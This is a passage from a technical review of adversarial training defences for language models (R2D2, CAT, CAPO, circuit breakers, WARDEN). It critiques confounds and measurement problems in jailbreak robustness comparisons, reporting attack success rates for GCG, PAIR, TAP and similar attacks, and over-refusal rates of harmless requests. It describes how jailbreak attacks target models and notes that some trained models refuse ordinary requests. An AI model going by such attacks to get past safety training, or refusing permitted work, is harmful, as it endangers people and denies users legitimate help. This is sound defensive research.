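Several later papers used R2D2 as their example of adversarial training, so its starting model matters beyond the paper that introduced it. To make R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues started from the pretrained Mistral-7B and trained it for 500 steps, which took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. At each step they used five steps of GCG to improve eight prompts from a pool of 180 attacked prompts, and every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool. The utility loss used UltraChat conversations.

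In the same run, the model had to learn to follow instructions, to refuse and to resist attacks, while CAT and circuit breakers start from models that already follow instructions and often refuse. R2D2 also has no undefended ASR, because it starts from a pretrained model and HarmBench does not support models that can't follow instructions. Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with other chat models instead. The table gives some of their ASRs, in percent, on the 400 text requests.

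| Model | Pretrained model | Later training | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Human jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Mistral-7B | UltraChat with R2D2's losses | 5.5 | 48.0 | 60.8 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B | UltraChat, then DPO | 69.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 66.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B | Instruction tuning | 69.8 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-7B | Meta's safety tuning | 32.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

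HarmBench (2024) gave as its headline result a GCG ASR of 5.9% for R2D2 and 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-chat (its full results differ slightly). This shows that the finished R2D2 model resisted GCG better than the finished Llama-2-chat, which is enough for someone choosing between the two models for their resistance to GCG. It doesn't show that R2D2 is a better way to train against GCG than Meta's safety tuning, because the pretrained models differ too.

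Pretraining probably doesn't explain much of this gap. After light tuning, models built on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B have similar GCG ASRs: 65.5% for Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2 without Meta's safety tuning, and 69.5% and 69.8% for the two ordinary chat models built on Mistral-7B. Strictly, the confound is how much the two pretrained models would differ if both were trained with R2D2 or both with Meta's tuning, and HarmBench includes neither comparison. But nothing in these figures suggests that R2D2 benefited from starting with Mistral-7B.

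The result also depends on the type of attack. R2D2 has a lower ASR than Llama-2-7B-chat on six of the seven attacks that search for tokens, but a higher ASR on all nine other attacks. R2D2's ASR averages about 19% over the 16 attacks, compared with 8% for Llama-2-7B-chat.

The comparison with Zephyr is better controlled, since both models were trained from the same pretrained model, with the same code and on the same conversations. But Zephyr then went through DPO, and R2D2 did not. The gap in robustness between them is the effect of R2D2's adversarial losses minus the effect of Zephyr's DPO. If DPO made Zephyr easier to attack, the comparison overstates how much the adversarial losses helped.

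That is a realistic possibility, because the DPO stage raised the ASR by 21 points under GCG and 33 under PAIR in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests of Tulu 3. Tulu 3 used different preference data, so these numbers are only a rough guide to Zephyr. An effect of that size would still leave R2D2 more than 40 points ahead of Zephyr under GCG, but it could account for R2D2's whole lead under PAIR (11 points) and TAP (6 points). The GCG results strongly support Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that adding R2D2 to Zephyr improved robustness against every attack, but the PAIR and TAP results support it only weakly. They also never added R2D2 to the finished Zephyr.

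HarmBench acknowledges the mismatch between R2D2 and Zephyr when comparing their usefulness. R2D2 scored 6.0 on the MT-Bench chat test and Zephyr 7.34, but the paper describes them as "not exactly comparable" because R2D2 had no DPO. It instead uses Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 6.5, as the reference. The same caution applies to attack success rate (ASR), where the paper calls Zephyr the natural comparison. Measuring the gain in safety against Zephyr and the loss of usefulness against Mistral-Instruct makes R2D2 look better than using either model as the reference for both. Compared with Mistral-Instruct on both measures, R2D2 scores half a point lower on MT-Bench, and its ASR is 64 points lower under GCG but less than 5 points lower under PAIR.

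### R2D2 as a baseline for embedding attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues compared CAT with R2D2 in a chart headed "Zephyr-7B". They trained CAT from Zephyr-7B-beta. For R2D2 they used the released model, which they correctly describe as a fine-tuned version of the pretrained Mistral-7B. The two methods therefore had different starting models, although both models in the chart derive from Mistral-7B.

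CAT's ASR under PAIR was 10%, much lower than R2D2's, which is 40% in the paper's text but 60% in its table and chart. R2D2 also answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests, while the CAT model answered nearly all of them. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that R2D2 overfits to safety. The overfitting could come from the method itself or from teaching a pretrained model to chat and to refuse in the same run.

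R2D2 evidently does not always cause severe over-refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues compared R2D2 with embedding-attack training based on CAT, both on Llama-2-7B-chat. They report averages over three random seeds, so they must have trained R2D2 themselves rather than used the single released model. Their R2D2 version complied with 93.8% of harmless requests, and the embedding-attack version with 94.4%. Their test was different, because GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and refusals were counted by searching for stock phrases. This could hide some over-refusal, but 93.8% is far above 42.5%.

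The PAIR results differ just as much. Both papers report ASRs from the HarmBench classifier:

| ASR under PAIR | Pretrained Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B-beta | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robustness training | – | 87.5% | 39.0% |
| R2D2 | 60% | – | 18.0% |
| Embedding-attack training | – | 10% | 17.7% |

The first two columns come from Xhonneux and colleagues and the third from Sheshadri and colleagues, who ran PAIR with their own settings. The methods tie on Llama-2-chat, but the figures for the Mistral family are 50 points apart. With the StrongREJECT judge, embedding-attack training leads on Llama-2-chat, but only by 3.0% to 6.5%. R2D2 did better on Llama-2-chat under GCG, the attack it trains on, with 2.8% against 8.0%.

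There are two main explanations for the PAIR results. Starting from the pretrained model may have handicapped R2D2, in which case much of the 50-point gap is due to confounding. Or embedding-attack training may be far better than R2D2 on Zephyr but no better on Llama-2-chat, which would be effect modification. Running R2D2 on Zephyr-7B-beta, the missing combination, would help decide between them. An ASR near 10% would mean the confound explains nearly all of the gap, while one near 60% would mean embedding-attack training has a real advantage on Zephyr. Differences in PAIR settings and training details could also contribute, so a careful test would rerun both methods on both models.

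### The baseline for circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues list the released R2D2 model as "Adv Trained" under the heading "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2", between that model without a defense and the same model with circuit breakers. A reader could assume that all three share a starting model. In a note above the results, they describe R2D2 as "an SFT-only model", meaning it had no preference tuning, but they don't mention there that it started from the pretrained model.

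Averaged over ten tests, the attack success rate was 76.7% for Mistral-Instruct, 31.7% for R2D2 and 9.8% for Mistral-Instruct with circuit breakers. The drop from 76.7% to 9.8% is measured on one starting model, but the 22-point gap between R2D2 and circuit breakers is between models with different starting points. R2D2 did slightly better under GCG and under an attack that translates requests into other languages, and circuit breakers did better on the other eight tests.

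R2D2 would tie with circuit breakers on Mistral-Instruct only if starting from that model lowered R2D2's average ASR by 22 points. The table above shows a larger difference between starting models, with R2D2's ASR under PAIR at 60% from pretrained Mistral-7B and 18% from Llama-2-chat. But Llama-2-chat resists attacks far better than Mistral-Instruct, so starting from Mistral-Instruct would probably help R2D2 less. Circuit breakers may well be the better method on Mistral-Instruct, but this comparison can't establish by how much.

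R2D2's apparent drop in MT-Bench score also depends on the score used for the reference model, Mistral-Instruct. Mazeika and colleagues report 6.5 for Mistral-Instruct, while Zou and colleagues report 7.6 for the same version. Both papers report 6.0 for R2D2, so the drop is 0.5 points in the first and 1.6 in the second. Zou and colleagues also found that R2D2 refused 10.6% of 500 ordinary user requests, compared with 2.0% for Mistral-Instruct and 3.4% with circuit breakers. The starting model may also have contributed to R2D2's higher refusal rate.

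On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. Zou and colleagues tested no adversarially trained version of that model, so the result does not show that circuit breakers outperform adversarial training on it.

All three papers that tested the released R2D2 model found it weak under PAIR, with ASRs of 48% to 60%. Because they all tested the same checkpoint, their agreement is good evidence about that checkpoint but much weaker evidence about how R2D2 affects other models.

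### Whether a shared starting model makes a comparison fair

Before accepting a comparison as fair because both methods ran on the same starting model, a reader should check that they did. For example, "Zephyr + R2D2" did not start from Zephyr, and the R2D2 model listed under Mistral-Instruct did not start from Mistral-Instruct. A shared pretrained model is not enough, because the starting models can still differ.

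If the premise is true, the bracket for the models becomes $Y(B,s)-Y(B,s)=0$, and this confound is gone. "Fair" is then a reasonable description of how the starting model was handled, but other confounds can remain, such as one team tuning its own method more carefully than the baseline.

The argument fails if "fair" means that the winner is the better method in general. A study on one model estimates $Y(A,s)-Y(B,s)$ only for that $s$. In the third invented case, A wins a fair study on Model 1 and B wins an equally fair one on Model 2. Whether published rankings reverse like this is a separate, empirical question.

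Some effect modification may occur. Circuit breakers are designed to preserve whatever usefulness the starting model has. R2D2 trains on UltraChat, which could teach a pretrained model a lot but a finished chat model very little. A method that preserves good behavior should therefore do best on a model that already behaves well, while one that teaches good behavior should improve a model more if it lacks that behavior.

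Researchers also change their recipes to suit the model. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues added examples of refusals to the training data and doubled the setting that scales the losses. Sheshadri and colleagues preserved usefulness on Llama-2-chat with supervised training on UltraChat, but on Llama-3 they penalized changes from the starting model's predictions. These choices are sensible, but they make $m$ a slightly different method on each model, which may be part of the reason if it works better on one than another.

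A single starting model is enough for some claims. A claim that something is possible, for example, needs only one good example. Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether training against embedding attacks can protect a model from text attacks, and tested this by running CAPO with and without the embedding attacks. Gemma started with a GCG attack success rate of 70%. Full CAPO reduced it to 17.5%, while the version without attacks left it at 67.5%. Since both versions started from the same model, this is strong evidence that the embedding attacks made the difference, and Gemma alone would have been enough to answer the question.

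Results from one model can also refute a general claim. The tie on Llama-2-chat, for example, is evidence against the claim that embedding-attack training always beats R2D2 under PAIR. But such results support a claim that one method "outperforms" another only if the claim names the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their abstract that LAT outperforms R2D2, and their evidence for this comes from Llama-2-7B-chat.

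Xhonneux and colleagues repeated their test on Phi-3-mini, where the GCG ASR was 25% before training, 27.5% after CAPO without attacks and 0% after full CAPO. Including the attacks therefore lowered the ASR by 50 percentage points on Gemma and 27.5 on Phi-3-mini, which is effect modification when measured in percentage points. However, full CAPO stopped every GCG attack on Phi-3-mini, though not on Gemma, so the reduction on Phi-3-mini was as large as it could be.

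## Measuring improvement when models start at different levels

A method can't remove more successful attacks than the starting model lets through, so a small drop in ASR may mean that the method failed or that there was little to remove. The same drop can also look small or large depending on how it's reported. Zhang and colleagues' tests of WARDEN illustrate the problem well because they include CAT on four starting models, with the same attacks before and after training.

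### The WARDEN experiments

In ordinary CAT, every attacked example in a training batch counts equally toward the loss. WARDEN instead trains against the worst reweighting of the batch that stays within a set distance $\epsilon$ of equal weights. In practice, this means replacing the average loss with

$$\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big),$$

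where $L_1,\dots,L_B$ are the losses on the $B$ attacked examples and $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each example's influence on training is then proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. If $\lambda+\kappa=1$, an example with a loss of 3 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1, but if $\lambda+\kappa=10$, it counts only about 1.2 times as much. One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ along with the model's weights, and another solves for the best $\lambda$ at every step.

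Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the reweighting by starting each WARDEN run from the same model as its baseline and leaving the rest of the baseline's recipe unchanged. They also retrained CAT from the public code. The table shows the results for these retrained CAT models, averaged over direct requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG on 40 HarmBench requests. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

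| Starting model | Undefended ASR | ASR after CAT | Points removed | Share removed | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.63% | 7.5% | 78.1 | 91% | 4.30 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 85% | 10% | 75.0 | 88% | 3.93 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 11.25% | 10.63% | 0.6 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5% | 6.25% | −1.25 | −25% | −0.24 |

### Four measures of gain

Let $p_0$ be the undefended ASR and $p_1$ the ASR after training. The difference $p_0-p_1$, in percentage points, is how many fewer of every 100 attacked requests obtain a harmful answer. This measure suits a developer who would otherwise release the starting model as it is. Its maximum is $p_0$, so it favors methods tested on models with a high undefended ASR.

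The share removed, $(p_0-p_1)/p_0$, is the proportion of previously successful attacks that the method stopped. A fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% both count as 50%. The maximum is always 100%, which makes models that start at different levels easier to compare. But when $p_0$ is small, one or two requests can change the result greatly.

The fall in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}-\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

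The change in log-odds measures the factor by which the method reduced the odds of a successful attack. Falls in attack success rate (ASR) from 50% to 10% and from 10% to about 1.2% count as equal, because both divide the odds by nine. Log-odds have no lower limit, but they are undefined when the ASR is exactly 0% or 100%, and robustness papers report many zeros.

The final ASR, $p_1$, is what matters to someone choosing between finished models, but on its own it is weak evidence of what the training achieved.

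CAT appears to remove most successful attacks in the Zephyr and Mistral rows but to do nothing in the Llama rows. The four drops average about 38 points, which isn't representative of any of the models. The final ASRs, however, are all between 6.25% and 10.63%. Llama-3-Instruct has the lowest, even though CAT did worst on it by the other three measures.

The choice of measure also affects claims about WARDEN. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it helps most when many attacks still succeed after the original method. With the learned $\lambda$, WARDEN lowered CAT's average ASR by 3.6 points on Zephyr, 4.4 on Mistral-Instruct, 2.9 on Llama-2-chat and 6.25 on Llama-3-Instruct. The largest drop was on Llama-3-Instruct, where CAT had left the fewest successful attacks, and WARDEN stopped all of them. However, Llama-3-Instruct then answered only 65% of harmless requests, compared with 100% after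 CAT alone. The evidence for their conclusion comes mainly from adding WARDEN to CAPO.

### Floor effects and the choice of scale

A floor effect occurs when a measure is so close to its minimum that it can't register further improvement. Suppose CAT reduces every model's underlying vulnerability by the same amount. If the ASR flattens out near zero, it will fall a lot for a weak model and very little for a strong one. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates this with memory. Two influences on the strength of a memory can be additive yet appear to interact when researchers measure the probability of recall, because that probability isn't a linear function of strength.

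According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, whether effect modification is present depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. If two factors both affect an outcome, effect modification will be present on at least one of these scales. The starting model and the method both affect the ASR, so it is not surprising in itself that a method's effect in percentage points varies between starting models. *Testing Interactions in Multinomial Processing Tree Models* recommends ratios for probabilities because they are confined to the range from 0 to 1, so differences between them can create an artificial interaction when effects are strong.

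Clinical trials have a similar problem with baseline risk, the risk a patient faces without treatment. A drug that halves the risk of a heart attack prevents 10 heart attacks per 100 patients whose risk is 20%, but only 1 per 100 patients whose risk is 2%. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know the absolute benefit, so reporting only ratios can also mislead. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of randomized trials, looked for two main problems, one of which was reliance on relative measures alone.

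In the original CAT experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT reduced the GCG ASR from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral-Instruct and from 42.5% to 5% on Llama-2-chat. The reduction was larger for Mistral-Instruct in percentage points (70 against 37.5) and in log-odds (3.5 against 2.6), but slightly larger for Llama-2-chat as a share of the starting ASR (88% against 80%). Because the ranking depends on the measure, these results don't show that CAT works better on one model than on the other.

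Plotting the ASR before and after training, with a line for each model, shows whether a change of scale could make an interaction disappear. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that some order-preserving transformation can always remove an interaction if the lines have different slopes but don't cross, and that none can if they do cross. Mistral-Instruct had a higher ASR than Llama-2-chat both before and after CAT, so such a transformation could remove the difference in CAT's effect on the two models.

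In Zhang and colleagues' results, the lines for Zephyr and Llama-2-chat do cross. Zephyr's average ASR was far higher before CAT (85.63% against 11.25%) and slightly lower afterward (7.5% against 10.63%). For CAT to have the same effect on both models on some scale $g$, the gap between the models would have to stay constant:

$$g(85.63)-g(11.25)=g(7.5)-g(10.63).$$

On any scale that preserves order, the left side is positive and the right side is negative. The final gap of 3 points is small enough to be due to chance, but even if the two models had tied after CAT, the right side would be zero and the equation would still fail. The effects could be equal only if Zephyr were actually still the weaker model after CAT and the scale stretched the small remaining gap to the size of the original one.

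### Whether Llama-2-chat was at the floor

The average for Llama-2-chat combines three attacks that left almost no room for improvement with one that left plenty. A floor effect is a reasonable explanation for the three weak attacks, which succeeded on at most 2 of the 40 requests before CAT. But GCG succeeded on 13 of the 40 requests (32.5%) both before and after CAT.

On Zephyr, by comparison, CAT reduced GCG ASR from 77.5% to 22.5%, a 71% reduction, or 2.5 in log-odds. The same percentage reduction would have left Llama-2-chat at about 9%, and the same reduction in log-odds at about 4%, which means two to four successful attacks instead of 13. The choice of scale can't explain a gap this large.

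The GCG attacks on Llama-2-chat were preventable. Elsewhere in the same table, adding WARDEN to CAT reduced their ASR to between 20% and 22.5%, and CAPO reduced it to zero. A floor effect therefore explains part of CAT's poor average on Llama-2-chat, but not its failure against GCG.

### The conflict over CAT on Llama-2-chat

Xhonneux and colleagues found the opposite for the same method, attack and starting model. The three available results, as numbers of successful GCG attacks out of 40, are:

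| Source of the CAT model | Tested by | Before CAT | After CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Xhonneux and colleagues | 17 | 2 |
| Released model | Zhang and colleagues | 13 | 12 |
| Retrained from public code | Zhang and colleagues | 13 | 13 |

Chance could explain the difference between the two teams' results before CAT, but it is unlikely to explain the difference after CAT. If the tests were independent samples of requests, a gap as large as 2 against 13 would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. Any explanation should therefore account for why the two teams nearly agree about the undefended model but disagree about the trained one.

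Both papers give Llama-2-7b-chat-hf as the starting checkpoint, but the training could still have differed. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Llama-2-chat for two epochs (passes through the data) and the other models for five, and they set a different cut-off for its away loss. Retraining it with the other models' settings would give a different result. However, Zhang and colleagues say they used the public configurations, and the released model did no better in their tests. If the original paper tested the released model, differences in retraining can't explain that row.

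The evaluations may also have differed, and small details can matter a lot. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on this same Llama-2 checkpoint, which begins every reply with an invisible whitespace token. GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 requests within 250 steps when it took this token into account and on 63% when it didn't. The researchers counted a request as broken if the attack worked at any step, so these figures are higher than those from a single final test. Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on CAT.

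System prompts can have an equally large effect. In the same paper, GCG's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Meta's template was 77% with a system prompt and 47% without it. Beyer and colleagues did not test whether CAT changes how much these details matter. A difference that shifted both ASRs equally would not explain the conflict.

Some settings do appear to affect trained models more. Dékány and colleagues trained a CAT version of Zephyr without quantization, and GCG succeeded against it on 12.5% of requests with 4-bit weights and 25% at full precision. The undefended model's ASR rose only from 85% to 90%. The attack's target wording may matter too. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here", but Beyer and colleagues found that several robustness-trained models, including CAT models, assign this opening an extremely low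 probability even for a harmless request. An attack that aimed for a different opening might succeed more often against these models.

The judge is another possible cause. Xhonneux and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, while Zhang and colleagues don't name their judge, chat template or system prompt. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT on more than 5 million replies and found that the gap between the two judges' ASRs varied by model and by attack, reaching about 25 points. Robustness training changes how a model writes, so two judges could score the undefended model similarly but the trained one differently.

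None of these papers varied the details one at a time for CAT on Llama-2-chat, so the cause remains unknown. A good first step would be to run the released model through both teams' evaluations and score all the replies with both judges. The name CAT also doesn't fully specify the training. For their CAT baseline, Hu and colleagues replaced the utility loss with a penalty for departing from the starting model, removed the loss cut-offs and set no limit on the size of the embedding changes. Their CAT results therefore can't establish what the original recipe does.

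### Stronger attacks and headroom

Researchers can avoid much of the floor problem by using attacks that often succeed against the undefended model. Zhang et al. and Dékány et al. both retrained CAT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on 40 requests, but attacks on the undefended model succeeded much more often in the second paper.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues, before → after CAT | Dékány and colleagues, before → after CAT |
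|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.5% → 2.5% | 25% → 0% |
| Human jailbreaks | 7.5% → 0% | 82.5% → 5% |
| AutoDAN | 0% → 0% | 22.5% → 0% |
| GCG | 10% → 22.5% | 47.5% → 7.5% |
| PAP | – | 45% → 30% |
| TAP | – | 47.5% → 47.5% |
| PAIR | – | 67.5% → 70% |
| Worst case | – | 90% → 82.5% |

Averaged over the four attacks that both papers used, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 6.25% in the first paper and fell from 44.4% to 3.1% in the second. CAT can clearly help a well-tuned model, but a test can show this only if its attacks succeed often enough before CAT for a drop to be measurable. Dékány and colleagues also tried I-FSJ, a few-shot attack that puts examples in the prompt. It succeeded 94% of the time against undefended Llama-3-Instruct and never after CAT.

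Headroom also makes real failures visible. On Llama-3-Instruct, CAT had plenty of room to improve robustness to TAP and PAIR but made no difference. MixAT reduced the PAIR ASR on the same model to 2.5%, so improvement was possible. Without these two attacks, a reader might conclude from Dékány and colleagues' results that CAT had nearly solved the problem on this model.

The worst-case ASR has the most room to fall, but it can obscure progress. CAT cut the success rates of four of the seven attacks to 7.5% or less, yet the worst-case ASR fell by only 7.5 points because PAIR and TAP still worked. Reporting the ASR for each attack alongside the worst case shows both the progress and the remaining vulnerabilities.

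### Uncertainty near zero

With 40 requests, even a well-run test gives an imprecise ASR. If $k$ of $n$ requests succeed, the standard error of $\hat p=k/n$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For 13 successes in 40, this is 7.4 points. Near zero the approximation fails, and an exact method such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Beyer and colleagues use, is better. It gives these 95% intervals for 40 requests:

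| Successful attacks | Measured ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| 4 | 10% | 2.8% to 23.7% |
| 13 | 32.5% | 18.6% to 49.1% |
| 17 | 42.5% | 27.0% to 59.1% |

A method that leaves no successful attacks and one that leaves two could easily be equally good. Relative measures exaggerate such differences. Going from two successes to one is a drop of 2.5 points, but also a 50% reduction and a fall of 0.72 in log-odds. The standard error of the change in log-odds is about 1.2, which is larger than the change itself.

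If an undefended model's ASR is low enough, improvement is impossible to demonstrate. With 40 requests, the undefended ASR must be at least 15% (6 successes) for even a defense that stops every attack to produce a statistically significant drop at the usual 5% level. In Zhang and colleagues' results, no attack reached 15% on undefended Llama-3-Instruct, and only GCG did on Llama-2-chat. The apparent harm from CAT on Llama-3-Instruct is also uncertain, since GCG succeeded on 4 requests before CAT and 9 after, a difference that could easily be chance. Pooling the four attacks adds less information than it seems to, because they all use the same 40 requests.

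These intervals account only for the choice of requests. Attacks such as PAIR also involve randomness, which Dékány and colleagues measured by attacking the same CAT version of Zephyr three times. PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the same 40 requests. GCG varied much less, with rates of 5%, 7.5% and 5%. The PAIR average, 21.7%, is close to the 20.8% they obtained with 240 requests, so the first run was probably unlucky for CAT. Models with very high or very low ASRs varied less between runs, so repeated runs matter most for partly effective training methods.

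Errors in the undefended ASR also distort the gain. If a starting model does unusually badly in its first test by chance, its ASR will probably be lower in a second test even without any training. The gain includes this drop, so a researcher who selects the starting models with the highest measured ASRs will tend to overestimate what the method achieved.

Judges can create a floor above zero. If a judge recognizes a share $t$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, a model with a true ASR of $p$ has an expected measured ASR of

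$$tp+f(1-p).$$

With $f=5\%$, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still have a measured ASR of 5%, the same as undefended Llama-3-Instruct in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that common judges do only slightly better than chance on replies to adversarial attacks and substantially overestimate how often attacks succeed. Judges can also miss harmful replies, and *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of replies could raise the share missed by up to 24 points. When the measured ASR is near zero, false alarms are quicker to check for than missed harmful answers. If it is 5% on 40 requests, checking for false alarms requires reading two replies, and checking for missed harmful answers requires reading the other 38.

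## How earlier safety tuning affects adversarial training

The starting model sets the ASR that a method can reduce, and it also affects the adversarial training itself. The losses are computed from the model's own probabilities, the attacks exploit its weaknesses, and some methods penalize departures from the original model. The same code can therefore train two models very differently.

### Losses at the first step

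If a reply is a single token to which the model gives probability $p$ under attack, the toward loss for a refusal is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the token's score is $-(1-p)$. The gradient has a size of 0.05 if the starting model already refuses with probability 0.95, and 0.99 if it refuses with probability 0.01. A well-tuned model therefore learns little from the toward loss unless the attack first makes refusal less likely. The away loss for a harmful reply is $\log p$, and its gradient is $1-p$, which is largest when the reply is already improbable. Without a limit, this loss keeps suppressing replies that the model would almost never give.

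Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with a very high away loss generally stopped answering harmless requests, and they noticed similar problems with the toward loss. They therefore set cutoffs of 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. Once a loss falls below its cutoff, its gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its usual size. The paper's text describes this rule, although its formula has the inequality reversed. A model with strong safety tuning could be past the away cutoff on many examples before training begins, and would learn almost nothing from the away loss on those examples. This may be why they gave Llama-2-chat a lower away cutoff of −7.5, although the paper gives no reason.

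DAT and circuit breakers use the original model as a reference for harmless text. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (ASD; Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) also uses it as a reference for harmful requests. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the plain request, while the copy in training receives an attacked version and generates a reply. If the reply is harmful, training moves that copy's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at each position. After each round, the trained model becomes the new teacher.

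This only works if the teacher refuses, so the researchers exclude requests that the teacher answers. Zephyr answers more than 80% of direct harmful requests, so this rule would exclude most of the data unless an added instruction made the teacher refuse. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested ASD on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B, which refuse most direct harmful requests, but they still gave the Llama teacher such an instruction.

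### Attack strength for each model

In CAT, the radius $\epsilon$ limits how far the attack can move each token embedding, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. In the main text, Xhonneux and colleagues report a radius of 0.05 for Mistral-Instruct and Llama-2-chat, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3, but the paper's list of settings gives 0.3 for CAT on Gemma and Phi-3.

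Adversarial training results are hard to compare across starting models. With CAT, PAIR's success rate fell from 90% to 77.5% against Mistral-Instruct and from 87.5% to 10% against Zephyr. The two share a pretrained model but were tuned differently before CAT. The limit on perturbation size during CAT was also 50% higher for Zephyr, so the gap can't be attributed to the earlier tuning alone.

Using one radius for every model doesn't make the training equally strong either. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* gives a theoretical reason. For a simplified linear transformer, it proves an upper bound on the error under attack that grows with

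$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix (how much it stretches inputs in different directions) and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger radius lowers the bound, but by an amount that depends on the embedding matrix. Real language models are far more complicated, so this only suggests that the same radius may protect two models differently.

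The paper's experiments used a radius of 0.05 and the same cutoffs for six models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the paper's six attacks, and the length-adjusted win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred the model's answers on ordinary tasks to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Starting model | ASR before → after CAT | Win rate before → after CAT | Points of win rate lost |
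|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 59.8% → 4.9% | 91.0% → 15.8% | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% → 2.1% | 86.0% → 45.7% | 40 |
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% → 7.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% | 40 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% → 6.1% | 64.0% → 41.8% | 22 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21.2% → 12.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.8% → 12.5% | 91.1% → 77.1% | 14 |

A model's undefended ASR is a poor predictor of how much win rate it loses in adversarial training. Llama-3.1, Gemma and Llama-2-chat all started near 21%, but Llama-3.1 lost about twice as much win rate as the other two. The final ASR is a better predictor, since the models that ended up safest generally lost the most. With only six models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that identical settings moved some models much further along the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

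These runs already used cutoffs of 1.0 and −3, which are looser than those in the original CAT, because the original cutoffs had reduced usefulness too much. Vicuna's win rate was only 23.6% with the original cutoffs, compared with 36.7% with the looser ones. The change made almost no difference for Llama-2-chat.

### CAPO's target depends on the original model

CAPO's dependence on the starting model follows from its loss. As before, $y$ is the refusal, $\hat y$ the harmful reply and $\hat x$ the attacked version of the request $x$. Define a model's margin as the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful reply:

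$$m_\theta(x)=\log f_\theta(y\mid x)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x).$$

A positive margin means that the refusal is more likely than the harmful reply. Write $f_0$ and $m_0$ for the original model's probabilities and margin. CAPO's loss uses the quantity

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid\hat x)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}=m_\theta(\hat x)-m_0(x),$$

and the loss is $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, where $\beta$ is a setting chosen by the researcher. It is smallest, at zero, when

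$$m_\theta(\hat x)=m_0(x)+\frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

The trained model's target margin under attack is the original model's margin without an attack, plus a constant. Xhonneux and colleagues list $\beta=0.25$ for Gemma and Phi-3, which makes the constant 2.

In an invented example, one starting model has a clean margin of +10 on a request and another has −10, so their targets are +12 and −8. If training succeeds completely, the first model will strongly favor refusal under attack, while the second will still assign the harmful reply about 3,000 times the probability of the refusal. The second model's target would be positive only if $\beta$ were below 0.05.

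CAT's toward and away losses add up to $-m_\theta(\hat x)$, which doesn't involve the original model. Its usual cutoffs take effect when the refusal's log-probability reaches −0.5 and the harmful reply's reaches −5, so the margin at the cutoffs is 4.5 for any starting model. CAPO should therefore do worse than CAT on models that rarely refuse, and could do better on models that refuse firmly.

This is derived from the published loss, and neither Xhonneux and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report the margins needed to test it directly. The derivation assumes that the minus sign in front of the squared term is a misprint, because minimizing the expression as printed would push the margin ever further from its target. It also assumes that training reaches the target on every example, and that CAT and CAPO calculate log-probabilities on the same scale.

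Another assumption is that the clean margin reflects how safe the model is. The refusal in the training data is always "Sorry, I can't do that." A model that reliably refuses with different wording might give this sentence a low probability, and so have a low margin despite being safe.

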